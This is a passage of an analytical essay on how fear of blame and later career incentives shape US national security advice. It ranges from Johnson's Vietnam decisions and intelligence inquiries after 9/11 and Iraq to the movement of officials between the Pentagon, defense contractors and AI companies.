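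The doubters at INR wrongly expected China to send fighter aircraft against American bombers from bases on its own territory, though it did send thousands of troops. But by June 1965 the other intelligence agencies had accepted INR's view that bombing would not change North Vietnam's course. President Lyndon Johnson received that advice and still committed major ground forces in late July, so neither a lack of expertise nor fear among analysts can explain his decision.

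### What Johnson and his advisers were afraid of

Johnson's private conversations are the best evidence of fear, and he feared voters and Congress rather than loyalty boards. In February 1964 he told the newspaper publisher John Knight that one option was to run from the conflict, but that if he did, "what they said about us leaving China would be just warming up", as quoted by Teaching American History.

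On May 27 Johnson telephoned Senator Richard Russell, an old friend who chaired the Armed Services Committee. The transcript from the Miller Center's Presidential Recordings Program, *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964*, shows that neither man saw a way to win. Russell said Vietnam was not important "a damn bit". Johnson expected every Republican to make an issue of it, though he thought the public knew little about Vietnam and cared less. He asked whether Congress would impeach a president who pulled out. Russell did not think so. The same day Johnson asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, what Vietnam was worth to him or to the country (*Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964*).

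Russell suggested a way to leave Vietnam without being blamed for it. The United States could help install a leader in Saigon who would ask the Americans to go, which would give Johnson "a good excuse for getting out". Johnson did not take up the idea. He asked how important Vietnam was, then brought up America's treaty obligations. Later in the call he said that most of his advisers wanted a show of force and feared that other countries would fall if Vietnam did. Johnson also voiced doubts, but those are not enough to separate his fear of blame from these policy reasons. He also worried about being blamed for fighting, and complained that 35 American deaths that year had already caused him enough trouble.

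Others who knew Johnson remembered different fears. Francis Bator, who had worked for Johnson, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* that Johnson thought backing away from Vietnam in 1965 would lead Congress to kill his Great Society domestic reforms. But according to The Foreign Service Journal (2021), the journalist Stanley Karnow quoted Johnson as saying that losing the Great Society was less terrible than being responsible for losing a war to the Communists. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA from 1966, recalled Johnson saying that he secretly agreed with the doves but that the Kennedys would tear him apart, a story Hughes repeats in the National Security Archive's *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later*. If Helms remembered correctly, Johnson by then feared rivals in his own party.

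Johnson drew a lesson from the Korean War as well as from the loss of China. In American Heritage's retelling, he believed that Truman and Acheson had lost the public's respect by failing to fight the war properly, and that the blame for China followed. Republicans were actually blaming Truman for China before the war began, but a president who remembered it Johnson's way would fear an unsuccessful war as well as a withdrawal.

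Senior officials and legislators also kept their doubts private. Senator Frank Church told Russell several times that he wished the country could get out of Vietnam but did not want to make a speech about it, though he made one that summer. Thomson described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials stayed silent on one issue to keep their influence on the next. In early 1965 a colleague on the National Security Council staff advised him to steer clear of Vietnam. Thomson left the government in 1966 and published his criticisms within two years, which is consistent with his having held back while in office.

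McNamara fits that pattern less well. According to *I Made Mistakes*, a history of his time at the Pentagon, he privately believed that the United States should never have taken on a combat role. He left the Pentagon in 1968 but did not speak up until 1995, and career incentives mostly cannot explain such a long delay. Loyalty or shame could, and the Foreign Service Journal reports that he at first attributed his silence to respect for the president he had served.

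### Later echoes

The closest parallel came after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Loftus writes that the fall of the shah, another autocratic American ally, again damaged Foreign Service careers. One useful result was that the State Department's training institute began teaching diplomats how to stay in contact with a government's opponents and avoid adopting the government's view of events.

More recent disputes have involved loyalty to an administration rather than softness toward a rival. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) criticized the Trump administration for changing promotion standards without explanation, in ways that appeared designed to politicize diplomacy. INR also lost some of its most experienced analysts to layoffs, according to The Steady State's *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*. The government can lose expertise this way even if it accuses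 no analyst of sympathizing with an enemy.

The State Department has also kept some Asian American diplomats away from the countries they know best. When Thomas Wong joined the Foreign Service more than a decade ago, security officers banned him from working in China. The Japan Times (2024) reports that their letter cited a vague potential for "foreign preference" and suggested he could be vulnerable to foreign influence. Wong had grown up in a Chinese-speaking household and studied in China, but he was also a West Point graduate who had served with the Army in the Balkans.

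In the 1950s the government punished officers for what they had reported, publicly enough to frighten their colleagues. The restriction on Wong was a private decision based on his background, and he could not have avoided it by writing more hawkish cables. Such a restriction could still deprive an embassy of people who speak Chinese and know the country. Unlike Davies, Wong kept his career while he fought it, and in the summer of 2023 he started work at the embassy in Beijing.

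## How intelligence inquiries assign blame

Intelligence inquiries mostly judge whole agencies, unlike the loyalty boards of the 1950s, which judged diplomats individually. After an attack or an embarrassment, Congress or the president appoints a panel. Its members, who already know how events turned out, search the files for signals that somebody missed or misread, describe what failed and recommend changes.

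This method works much better for misses than for false alarms. After an attack, investigators can see which of many thousands of reports mattered and ask why nobody acted on them. After a needless alert, there is usually no such event to work back from. Successful warnings also leave little trace. Tetlock and Mellers point out that if an agency had held usable information about the September 11 plot, the attacks would not have happened. Investigators therefore see the warnings that officials ignored, but seldom see the ones that worked or the many that came to nothing. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which people showed less hindsight bias after explaining how the opposite outcome could have happened. A commission could try the same exercise, but it isn't required to.

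### The missile estimate of 1995

One US estimate drew three reviews although nothing had yet gone wrong. In November 1995 the intelligence agencies judged that within fifteen years no new foreign power would develop or acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten North America. This judgment made a national missile defense look less urgent. Many Republicans in Congress wanted such a defense, and some members of Congress alleged that politics had influenced the analysts.

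*Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, objected that the estimate stated its main finding with 100 percent certainty despite gaps in the intelligence. Congress also required an independent review by a panel, which Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, led. The panel's report, released in the CIA's *Missile Threats* (1996), cleared the analysts of political bias but called the estimate "politically naive". The panel thought the evidence for the main finding was even stronger than the estimate made it look, because China had taken more than twenty years to develop one of its intercontinental missiles, and any country that built one would have to test it in flight, where others could see it.

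But the panel also found serious gaps. The drafters had worked in haste, given too little thought to Alaska and Hawaii, and too easily dismissed cruise missiles and short-range missiles fired from ships. The panel blamed senior managers for failing to supervise a politically explosive estimate, but did not call for anyone to be removed. It wanted a standing team of outsiders to look for unexpected ways a country might obtain a missile.

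One of the panel's recommendations could have made later estimates more hawkish. The panel wanted unusually thorough analysis whenever a conclusion might be unwelcome to the office that had requested the estimate. The Pentagon's missile defense organization and Space Command had requested this one, and a small threat was probably less welcome to them than a large one. If agencies with an interest in a threat request most of the estimates about it, reassuring conclusions will have to meet a higher standard than alarming ones.

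Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, complained to Gates that the panel had never heard from the members of Congress who alleged bias, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress had already provided for a second commission in a defense law passed in September 1996, before the Gates panel reported. The commission worked in 1998 under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary. Like the Team B exercise of 1976, it brought in outsiders to reassess the agencies' conclusions.

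The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) is far more alarming. It concluded that a country with a well-developed industry based on Soviet Scud missiles could, with foreign help, fly an intercontinental missile within about five years of deciding to. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years, and might get "little or no warning" before the missile was deployed. The nine commissioners were unanimous about the threat but disagreed about how to respond, so their finding was more than an argument for missile defense.

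The commission did not convince the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote in a letter on August 24, 1998, that they still expected the intelligence agencies to give the necessary warning of a homegrown missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* excerpts the letter. A week later, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. It failed to put its satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American analysts and seemed to prove the commission right.

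*Rumsfeld Reprise* (Thielmann, 2003) describes two changes the agencies made in their next full estimate on the subject, in 1999. They had previously dated a threat from when a missile was ready for military use, but now dated it from the first flight test, which moved every projected date earlier. They also gave more prominence to what a country "could" do than to what it was likely to do. Early in the estimate, they wrote that Iraq could test a missile able to reach the United States "in a few years". They mentioned only near the end that analysts disagreed about whether Iraq was likely to test such a missile with a heavier payload even by 2015.

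Greg Thielmann, who had run the State Department's office for missile intelligence, wrote as a critic of Rumsfeld soon after the invasion of Iraq. Supporters of the Rumsfeld Commission thought it had corrected estimates of the missile threat rather than distorted them. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* credits the commission with recognizing that missile programs in poorer countries need not follow the American pattern.

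The 1995 judgment held up, as North Korea did not successfully test an intercontinental missile until 2017, seven years after the estimate's period ended. The Rumsfeld Commission's claim is much harder to assess because its five years begin with a decision to build a missile, which might be secret. If a country has no missile after five years, it may never have decided to build one. Thielmann concluded that the commission had been wrong either about what these countries intended or about how fast they could work.

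Neither Congress nor the president appointed a commission to find out which. In 2001 Rumsfeld became defense secretary again, with another of the commissioners, Paul Wolfowitz, as his deputy. Both men had other qualifications, but their warning, which looked exaggerated a few years later, did not keep them from being appointed.

### September 11 and Iraq

The 9/11 Commission wrote in its July 2004 report that it did not aim to assign individual blame, and it recognized the danger of hindsight. It traced a series of missed chances to catch the hijackers. The CIA had learned of a January 2000 meeting in Malaysia that two of them attended, but nobody put them on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix had warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The Commission sorted the failures into those of imagination, policy, capabilities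 and management.

Congress responded by creating a director of national intelligence and a national center for counterterrorism, and the agencies came under pressure to share what they knew. These changes were meant to correct one error, but they helped to cause the next. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of SIPRNet, a shared government network from which Chelsea Manning, an Army private in Iraq, copied thousands of confidential documents for WikiLeaks in 2010. Critics had accused the CIA of ignoring the spirit of reform because it stayed off the network, but its decision looked wise after the leak.

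The Iraq error could also have been an overcorrection for September 11. The attacks and a congressional inquiry already under way could have made analysts afraid of another miss. The 9/11 Commission's report came too late to influence them, because the agencies completed their estimate on Iraqi weapons in October 2002, before the commission existed.

Analysts also had older reasons to fear underrating Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that its nuclear program was far more advanced than the agencies had thought. In Thielmann's view, the Rumsfeld Commission had also taught analysts to assume that a capability existed if nobody could disprove it. Because all three lessons pushed analysts in the same direction, nobody can say how much each contributed. The lessons also didn't affect all analysts equally. The State Department's analysts had lived through the same events but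 dissented from the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

The estimate also said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but American inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments, and blamed groupthink. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraqi weapons. Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions, although the commission thought the climate had discouraged skepticism.

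These inquiries put most of the blame on the people who wrote the intelligence. Silberman and Robb had no authority to investigate how the White House used it, and the Senate committee did not publish its findings on the administration's public statements until June 2008. If Kaufmann is right that the White House did most of the exaggerating of the threat, the first inquiries largely examined people who were not mainly responsible for it.

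The agencies did change how they worked. Managers checked sources more carefully, estimates included explanations of their probability words, and in 2007 a new directive required analysts to describe the quality of their sources and consider alternative explanations. But an analyst can follow all these rules and still be wrong. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) summarizes Tetlock and Mellers's concern that agencies often hold working analysts more accountable for procedure than for accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers found no evidence that the analytic techniques taught in the agencies' training courses had their assumed benefits.

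### The Iran estimate of 2007

In December 2007 the agencies published their main judgments on Iran, saying with high confidence that it had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. Two years earlier they had judged that Iran was determined to build a weapon. In a footnote, they defined "program" as weapons design and secret enrichment, excluding the declared enrichment plants, which were still running. Many readers missed the distinction, and critics complained that the agencies had put the reassuring part first.

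Some of those critics suspected an overcorrection for Iraq. An editorial in The Wall Street Journal named three of the officials involved and attacked them as partisan opponents of President Bush. This is close to what the theory of unequal blame predicts, since the conclusion sounded soft on a rival and critics questioned the motives of the people behind it. But the attacks did not end careers. Thomas Fingar, one of the three and chair of the council that produced the estimate, stayed in his post until late 2008.

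Later evidence mostly supported the estimate, even though it is the most plausible case of overcorrection after Iraq. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and had carried out only some activities after that. The drafters' clearest mistake was in how they presented the estimate.

### Who lost a post

Very few senior intelligence officials lost their jobs over either September 11 or Iraq. If inquiries punished misses more than false alarms, more careers should have ended over September 11 than over Iraq. George Tenet ran the CIA for almost three years after the attacks. He resigned in June 2004, citing his family, a month before the Senate committee published its criticism of the Iraq estimate, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. In 2005 the CIA's inspector general recommended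 that a board review the conduct of Tenet and other officials before September 11, but the new director, Porter Goss, declined to convene one.

In May 2005 The Washington Post reported that two Army analysts had received performance awards in each of the previous three years. Both had worked on the mistaken claim that Iraq wanted its aluminum tubes for a nuclear program. The awards may have been for other work, but the error evidently did not stop the analysts from receiving them.

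The two warships described earlier are a closer comparison, since both captains served in the Persian Gulf and made their errors fourteen months apart. The captain of the USS Stark, which failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet, lost his command, received a reprimand and retired. The captain of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, kept his command and later received a medal for his service as captain. The Navy acknowledged in its inquiry that the Vincennes crew had made mistakes, but no officer was formally punished.

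This fits the claim of unequal blame better than anything in the records of the big commissions. But the miss killed American sailors and the false alarm killed foreign civilians, so the Navy may have been punishing the loss of its own people and ship, whichever kind of error had caused it.

Inquiries do sometimes pursue an overreaction as hard as a missed threat. The false alarm over Iraq led to several inquiries in the United States and a seven-year British one under John Chilcot, which examined ministers as well as spies. But that false alarm came to light only because it led to an invasion. When an exaggerated warning leads only to a larger defense budget or an abandoned treaty, usually no comparable event exposes the error. Thielmann argues that the Rumsfeld Commission's report helped to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which President Bush withdrew in 2002. The critical review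 the report received on its fifth anniversary was a magazine article by a retired official, not a government inquiry.

### Whether agencies swing from one error to the other

Tetlock and Mellers call the swing between misses and false alarms the "beta-shift cycle", after beta, the term for a threshold in signal detection theory. Politicians have a reason to let it continue, because the alternative is to say in advance how many misses they would accept. Few would admit to tolerating any chance of missing a radiological bomb in an American city, but zero tolerance, taken literally, means accepting unlimited false alarms. It is easier for them to leave the threshold vague and blame the agency afterwards.

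A cycle like this should leave a clear pattern in forecasts. If an agency responds to criticism for false alarms only by raising its threshold for issuing warnings, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. If it has learned to judge threats better, false alarms will fall without a rise in misses.

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2021) scored 199 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Almost 80 percent were correct. Accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent by 1960, and most of the early errors were false alarms.

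The counts in Miller's online appendix make it possible to separate thresholds from accuracy:

| Years | Predicted proliferation: right / wrong | Predicted none: right / wrong | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 / 18 | 7 / 4 | 78% | 72% |
| 1960–66 | 43 / 8 | 92 / 13 | 77% | 8% |

The hit rate hardly changed, while the false alarm rate fell sharply. In the earlier model's terms, *d′* rose from about 0.2, which is little better than guessing, to about 2.1. A change of threshold alone could not have produced this rise, so the analysts became much better at telling the countries apart.

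Miller credits learning from early failures and tests several other explanations. Vaguer wording does not explain the improvement, since the share of judgments too vague to score was slightly lower in the 1960s. New spy satellites mostly photographed other countries' programs. President Kennedy gave proliferation a higher priority, but only after the improvement had begun. The gain was about 70 percentage points for countries the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958, and only about 14 points for the rest, which suggests that collecting more information about the target countries helped.

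These judgments offer limited lessons about assessing rivals, because many concern the same countries and most of the repeated early false alarms were about friendly ones, such as Canada, Sweden and West Germany. Analysts who decided that Canada did not want the bomb ran little risk of looking soft. Analysts also improved without any public commission to punish them. The January 1961 post-mortem that Miller mentions was about the failure to detect Israel's nuclear program in time.

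*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined the 1,514 forecasts mentioned earlier, made by fifteen Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011, after the invasion of Iraq. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their main fault was too much caution. The adjustment that best corrected their numbers changed 75 percent to 90 percent and 25 percent to 10 percent. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found underconfidence again in 2,013 forecasts that used words instead of numbers.

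The analysts were more cautious about questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest this may be because analysts have to defend their forecasts to several skeptical audiences and know the consequences of a mistake on an important question. This looks like a mild effect of blame. Analysts who cared only about protecting themselves from blame would have kept their forecasts near 50 percent, but few of these forecasts were between 40 and 60 percent.

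The Canadians also did not lean toward predicting that things would happen. Their average forecast was within one percentage point of the actual rate. This tests for hawkishness only indirectly, because the forecasts covered both welcome and unwelcome events, and some predicted that an event would not occur. The numbers also appeared only in internal drafts, where a mistake would have been less embarrassing than in a finished report.

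American reports from a few years later did worse. Friedman cites a study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of 99 forecasts, which were overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall. They tended to overstate the chance of an event, as one would expect from agencies afraid of failing to warn of one. But other analysts had to translate the reports' vague wording into percentages, so some of the error may come from the translation. The questions may also have been unusually hard.

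Friedman, whose own surveys found overconfidence, is not surprised that these studies disagree, since each covers a fairly small number of judgments by a narrow group of people. None of them follows one agency through a scandal about a miss and then a scandal about a false alarm, so they cannot show whether the cycle exists. The agencies could settle the question with their own records, but *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

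### October 7 and Minab

Israel knew Hamas was an enemy but failed to foresee its attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack and dismissed it as unrealistic, despite having kept a devil's-advocate unit since the 1973 war. In February 2025 the military published the results of its own investigations, which found that commanders had wrongly believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and that they would have ample warning if this changed.

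The failure to foresee the October 7 attack ended the careers of senior Israeli security officials. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, took responsibility for the failure and resigned in April 2024. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, left in March 2025. Ronen Bar, the head of the internal security service Shin Bet, left that June, after the government had tried to dismiss him and he had said he would resign over October 7. Benjamin Netanyahu remained prime minister. At the end of 2025, his government had still not appointed a state commission of inquiry, for which the president of the Supreme Court would choose the members. His coalition instead backed a bill that would let politicians choose them.

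The strike on a school in Minab was an error of the opposite kind. It killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the targeting system used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. As of November 26, 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

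## Job moves between defense agencies and technology firms

Most security officials never face an inquiry, but many look for another job when they leave government. Defense contractors, investment firms and AI companies hire them, and the hope of such a job could affect the advice they give while still in government.

### How a later job could affect advice

An official who hopes to join a contractor has a financial reason not to question its products or the threat that justifies them. This could make advice hawkish even if blame were equal. In the earlier model, blame of 1 for each mistake puts the threshold for firmness at 0.5. If recommending firmness also improves the official's job prospects by the equivalent of 0.5 units of blame, the threshold drops to 0.25. A precaution that would annoy a likely employer also becomes less attractive, because losing the job adds to *K*, the personal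 cost of acting.

Money may not be the main influence. Officials who work with an industry for years can come to share its outlook sincerely. Former officials can persuade their old colleagues, which would distort the advice of people who never changed jobs. Firms may also hire people who already agree with them, in which case the job doesn't change their judgment.

The best-known cases involve products rather than threats. *March of the Four-Stars* (Hartung and Fisher, 2023) reports that General James Cartwright stopped the Army from canceling a surveillance balloon in 2010 and joined the board of its maker, Raytheon, after he retired. General James Mattis pressed the Army to use blood-testing equipment from Theranos while he ran US Central Command, and he later joined the company's board. The equipment did not work, and Mattis said the company had not told him about its limitations. The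 Navy wanted to decommission several Littoral Combat Ships, arguing that keeping them would leave it "less capable, less lethal, and less ready", but retired Navy officers with jobs at contractors helped to save them.

None of these cases required anyone to exaggerate the threat from a rival, and a hawk should have wanted the Navy to get rid of the ships. In 2012, when he was already on Raytheon's board, Cartwright also chaired a commission that proposed cutting the US nuclear arsenal to 900 weapons. Raytheon had little to lose from that proposal, but it shows that a seat on a contractor's board does not make someone hawkish about everything.

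### What the rules cover

US law mostly restricts what former officials may do for an employer rather than which employer they may join. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) sets out the main rules for people leaving the Pentagon:

- **Pay.** Officials who had certain roles in contracts worth more than $10 million cannot take pay from that contractor for a year. A division of the same company that makes something different can hire them immediately.
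- **Contracts they handled.** Former officials can never represent an employer to the government on a contract in which they were personally and substantially involved. For contracts that were only under their responsibility in their last year, the ban lasts two years.
- **Their old agency.** Senior officials must wait a year before trying to influence their former agency on an employer's behalf.
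- **Lobbying.** Section 1045 of a 2017 defense law bars one- and two-star officers from lobbying on Pentagon matters for a year, and three- and four-star officers for two. It treats civilians of equivalent rank the same way.

The biggest gap is for work behind the scenes. The criminal law lets a former official who ran a contract advise the contractor on it, as long as the official does not contact the agency or share non-public information. Section 1045 also restricts some behind-the-scenes help with lobbying. But *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations* (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024), a study that Congress required, reports that the Pentagon interprets this restriction as covering only the lobbying of other agencies. The Pentagon's inspector general does not count alleged or confirmed violations.

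The rules on these job moves cover contracts and contacts with officials, so they do little to restrain a retired general who warns the public about a rival country. Ulrich, in *"Cashing In" Stars*, worries about retired officers who are paid by a defense firm, a media outlet and the government at the same time. Viewers may not know that a general speaking on television has a financial stake in the issue.

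Political appointees now face fewer restrictions than they did under President Biden. The White House's *Executive Order 13989* (2021) made every appointee sign an ethics pledge. The order lengthened the wait before appointees could join lobbying firms and banned them for a year from "shadow lobbying", or advising lobbyists without contacting officials directly, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025). President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and did not replace the pledge, as Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm* reports.

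In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen section 1045. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon Wants To Make Military-Industrial Complex’s Revolving Door Spin Even Faster*, the proposal would drop the one-year lobbying ban for one- and two-star officers and all the limits on behind-the-scenes work. The most senior officers would still be barred for two years, but only from lobbying the part of the department where they had worked. The Pentagon said the current limits could hurt recruitment and cut it off from its former officials' expertise. The advocacy group Public Citizen replied that the department's leaders, many of them from industry, seemed to be protecting their own job prospects, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more*. A similar request failed in 2020.

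### How many officials move

Published revolving-door rates range from about 2 percent to over 80 percent, mainly because studies differ in which officials and employers they include.

| Count | Who counts as a former official | Which jobs count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Senior officials and mid-level purchasing staff who left the Pentagon in 2014–2019 | Any job at 14 large contractors in 2019 | 1,718 of 100,660 (1.7%) |
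| Levine and colleagues | Former senior Pentagon officials | Any job at the 10 largest contractors | About 2% |
| Levine and colleagues | Former senior Pentagon officials | Any job at the 100 largest contractors | About 25% |
| Hartung and Fisher | Four-star officers who retired from June 2018 to July 2023 | Board member, adviser, executive, consultant or lobbyist for arms firms, or work at a firm that invests in them | At least 26 of 32 (81%) |

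Of the 1,718 former officials, 1,616 were mid-level purchasing staff, such as program managers and contracting officers, and 102 were senior, including 75 generals and admirals. Critics often describe all 1,718 as senior. An earlier GAO review found 2,435 former officials at contractors in 2006, a figure that POGO's *Brass Parachutes* cites. That review covered 52 companies rather than 14, so the two totals do not show that fewer officials are moving to contractors.

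Hartung and Fisher's broad definition captures a shift that counting only large contractors would miss. Fifteen of the four-star officers became advisers or board members at small or medium-sized arms firms, while only five or six went to one of the ten largest contractors. Four joined investment firms. Stars and Stripes (2023) also reported this shift toward startups and financiers. It has continued since then. General Chris Cavoli, for example, joined Valor Equity Partners in 2025 after 38 years in the Army, according to the Hoover Institution's *Understanding The Civilian-Military Relationship In American Democracy*.

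Two widely different figures on lobbying can both be true because they cover different groups. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2023, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that 91 percent of the government employees whom top defense companies hired had become registered lobbyists. Levine and colleagues found that well under 1 percent of former senior Pentagon officials were lobbyists for the 100 largest contractors. Warren's staff had counted 672 people who worked for the top 20 companies as lobbyists, board members or executives, according to *The revolving door for military lobbyists is stronger than ever* (Giorno, 2023). That count includes former members of Congress but leaves out everyone the companies hired as engineers or project managers. Levine and colleagues started with everyone who had left a senior Pentagon job, most of whom never joined a large contractor.

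### AI companies and investors

People move between defense agencies and technology firms in both directions. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) says the company was trying to convince skeptics that it was doing enough to make its models safe. Nakasone said he wanted to help ensure that artificial general intelligence is safe and beneficial, according to Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). His background is in cybersecurity, which is more useful for stopping foreign spies from stealing a model than for judging whether the model might escape control.

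Technology firms have also hired from Congress. Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years* counts 21 former members of the armed services committees and 10 senior staff. Mike Gallagher, who had chaired a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, became an executive at the data company Palantir. Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director, is chief strategy officer at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Gallagher was warning about China long before Palantir hired him, so it looks more like the company chose someone who already held these views than like the job changed his mind.

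In 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as officers in a new unit, the Executive Innovation Corps: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Kevin Weil and Bob McGrew, who have both worked at OpenAI. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) also lists people from industry in more powerful posts. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, and Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon named 15 people to its Defense Policy Board, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Palantir's Theo Wold.

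Venture capitalists put between $40 billion and $49 billion into defense in 2025, depending on the estimate. An investor writing for CNAS (2026) explains that the returns depend on "real and sustained demand signals" from the Pentagon and Congress. A serious and lasting threat from China would create that demand. Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer and an Army officer, co-wrote a 2026 book describing the threat as the worst since the Cold War. Palantir would benefit if the public shared this view, which he may well hold sincerely.

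The same people can influence AI policy. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, told the Bulletin that leading AI companies portray too much regulation as a danger to national security. Officials who accept that argument see a precaution against loss of control as a concession to China. The Bulletin also reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, changed a 2026 executive order before approving it. The order asks companies to let the government review new models for 30 days before release, and is weaker than an earlier White House version. His changes could reflect a financial interest or a sincere dislike of regulation.

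### Whether later jobs change judgment

These counts and appointments show that the prospect of a job could have influenced officials, but not that it did. To show influence, a study has to compare what officials did with what they would have done without that prospect.

Levine and colleagues used the two-year lobbying ban on three- and four-star officers, introduced by section 1045 in December 2017, to test how much officers care about later jobs. A two-star officer could avoid the ban by retiring instead of accepting promotion. If industry jobs mattered a great deal, more two-star officers should have left after 2017, while one-star officers, who are rarely promoted directly to three stars, should have behaved as before. The study found no sustained rise in departures among two-star officers or the most senior civilians.

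But the extra restriction lasted only a year, and the data could not show whether the officers who left were the most talented. The interviews were also mixed. A retired three-star officer said that friends had turned down a third star because companies want people young enough to work for about ten years. A retired four-star officer said his colleagues did not think about their next job until a few months before leaving. If he is right, officers give most of their advice before the prospect of a job could influence it much.

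Outside defense, economists have found clearer effects. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann matched US patent examiners' decisions to the firms that later hired them. Examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers, and much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring.

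*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its main results suggested that the prospect of private work made lawyers enforce the law more aggressively, presumably to show their skill, although lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. The effect of job prospects therefore depends on what future employers want to see, and a defense contractor might prefer a tough negotiator to a pliable one.

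An exaggerated estimate of a rival's missiles also benefits a whole industry rather than one firm, as a patent does, so no single company has much reason to reward the analyst who wrote it. On this reasoning, job prospects should distort decisions about particular products more than judgments about threats, which fits the cases of Cartwright and Mattis.

Most studies of defense itself measure something other than threat judgments. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), by Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser, examined stock prices around announcements of Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees under six administrations. Shares in the appointees' former companies rose more than expected, while those of close competitors did not. Investors evidently valued the connection, but they may have expected it to bring better information rather than favoritism.

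Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute counted how often major American newspapers cited think tanks in articles about military aid to Ukraine. In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023), he reported that 85 percent of the citations went to think tanks with funding from the defense industry. This figure cannot show that the money changed what anyone wrote, since contractors may fund analysts who already agree with them. The Quincy Institute itself campaigns for a less military foreign policy.

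Jost and colleagues have already scored the biographies of more than a thousand people who attended meetings with Cold War presidents. For a direct test, researchers could add each person's later employer and check whether those who went to contractors gave more hawkish advice as they neared retirement than they had earlier. If their advice was equally hawkish throughout, that would point to selection rather than career incentives.

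### The case for hiring from industry

Governments need people who understand the technology they buy and regulate. GAO accepts that both the Pentagon and its contractors benefit when former officials go to work for contractors. In Levine and colleagues' interviews, former officials described themselves as translators who explain the military's needs to companies and the companies' products to the military. They thought many small firms would never have entered the defense market without such help. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for startups that have never dealt with Pentagon purchasing rules.

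The interviews also gave fairly strong anecdotal evidence that the restrictions deter civilians with specialized skills. Most AI expertise is in a few companies, so tighter rules on later employment could leave an agency with officials who have no conflict of interest but can't evaluate a model.

People from AI companies might also bring concern about the technology with them. In 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed an open letter opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The letter is about what governments might do with AI, not about AI escaping control, but its signers were willing to criticize their industry's customers. OpenAI employees are also backing a political action committee that wants stronger AI regulation, and the head of Google DeepMind has called for a new agency to oversee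 the most advanced models.

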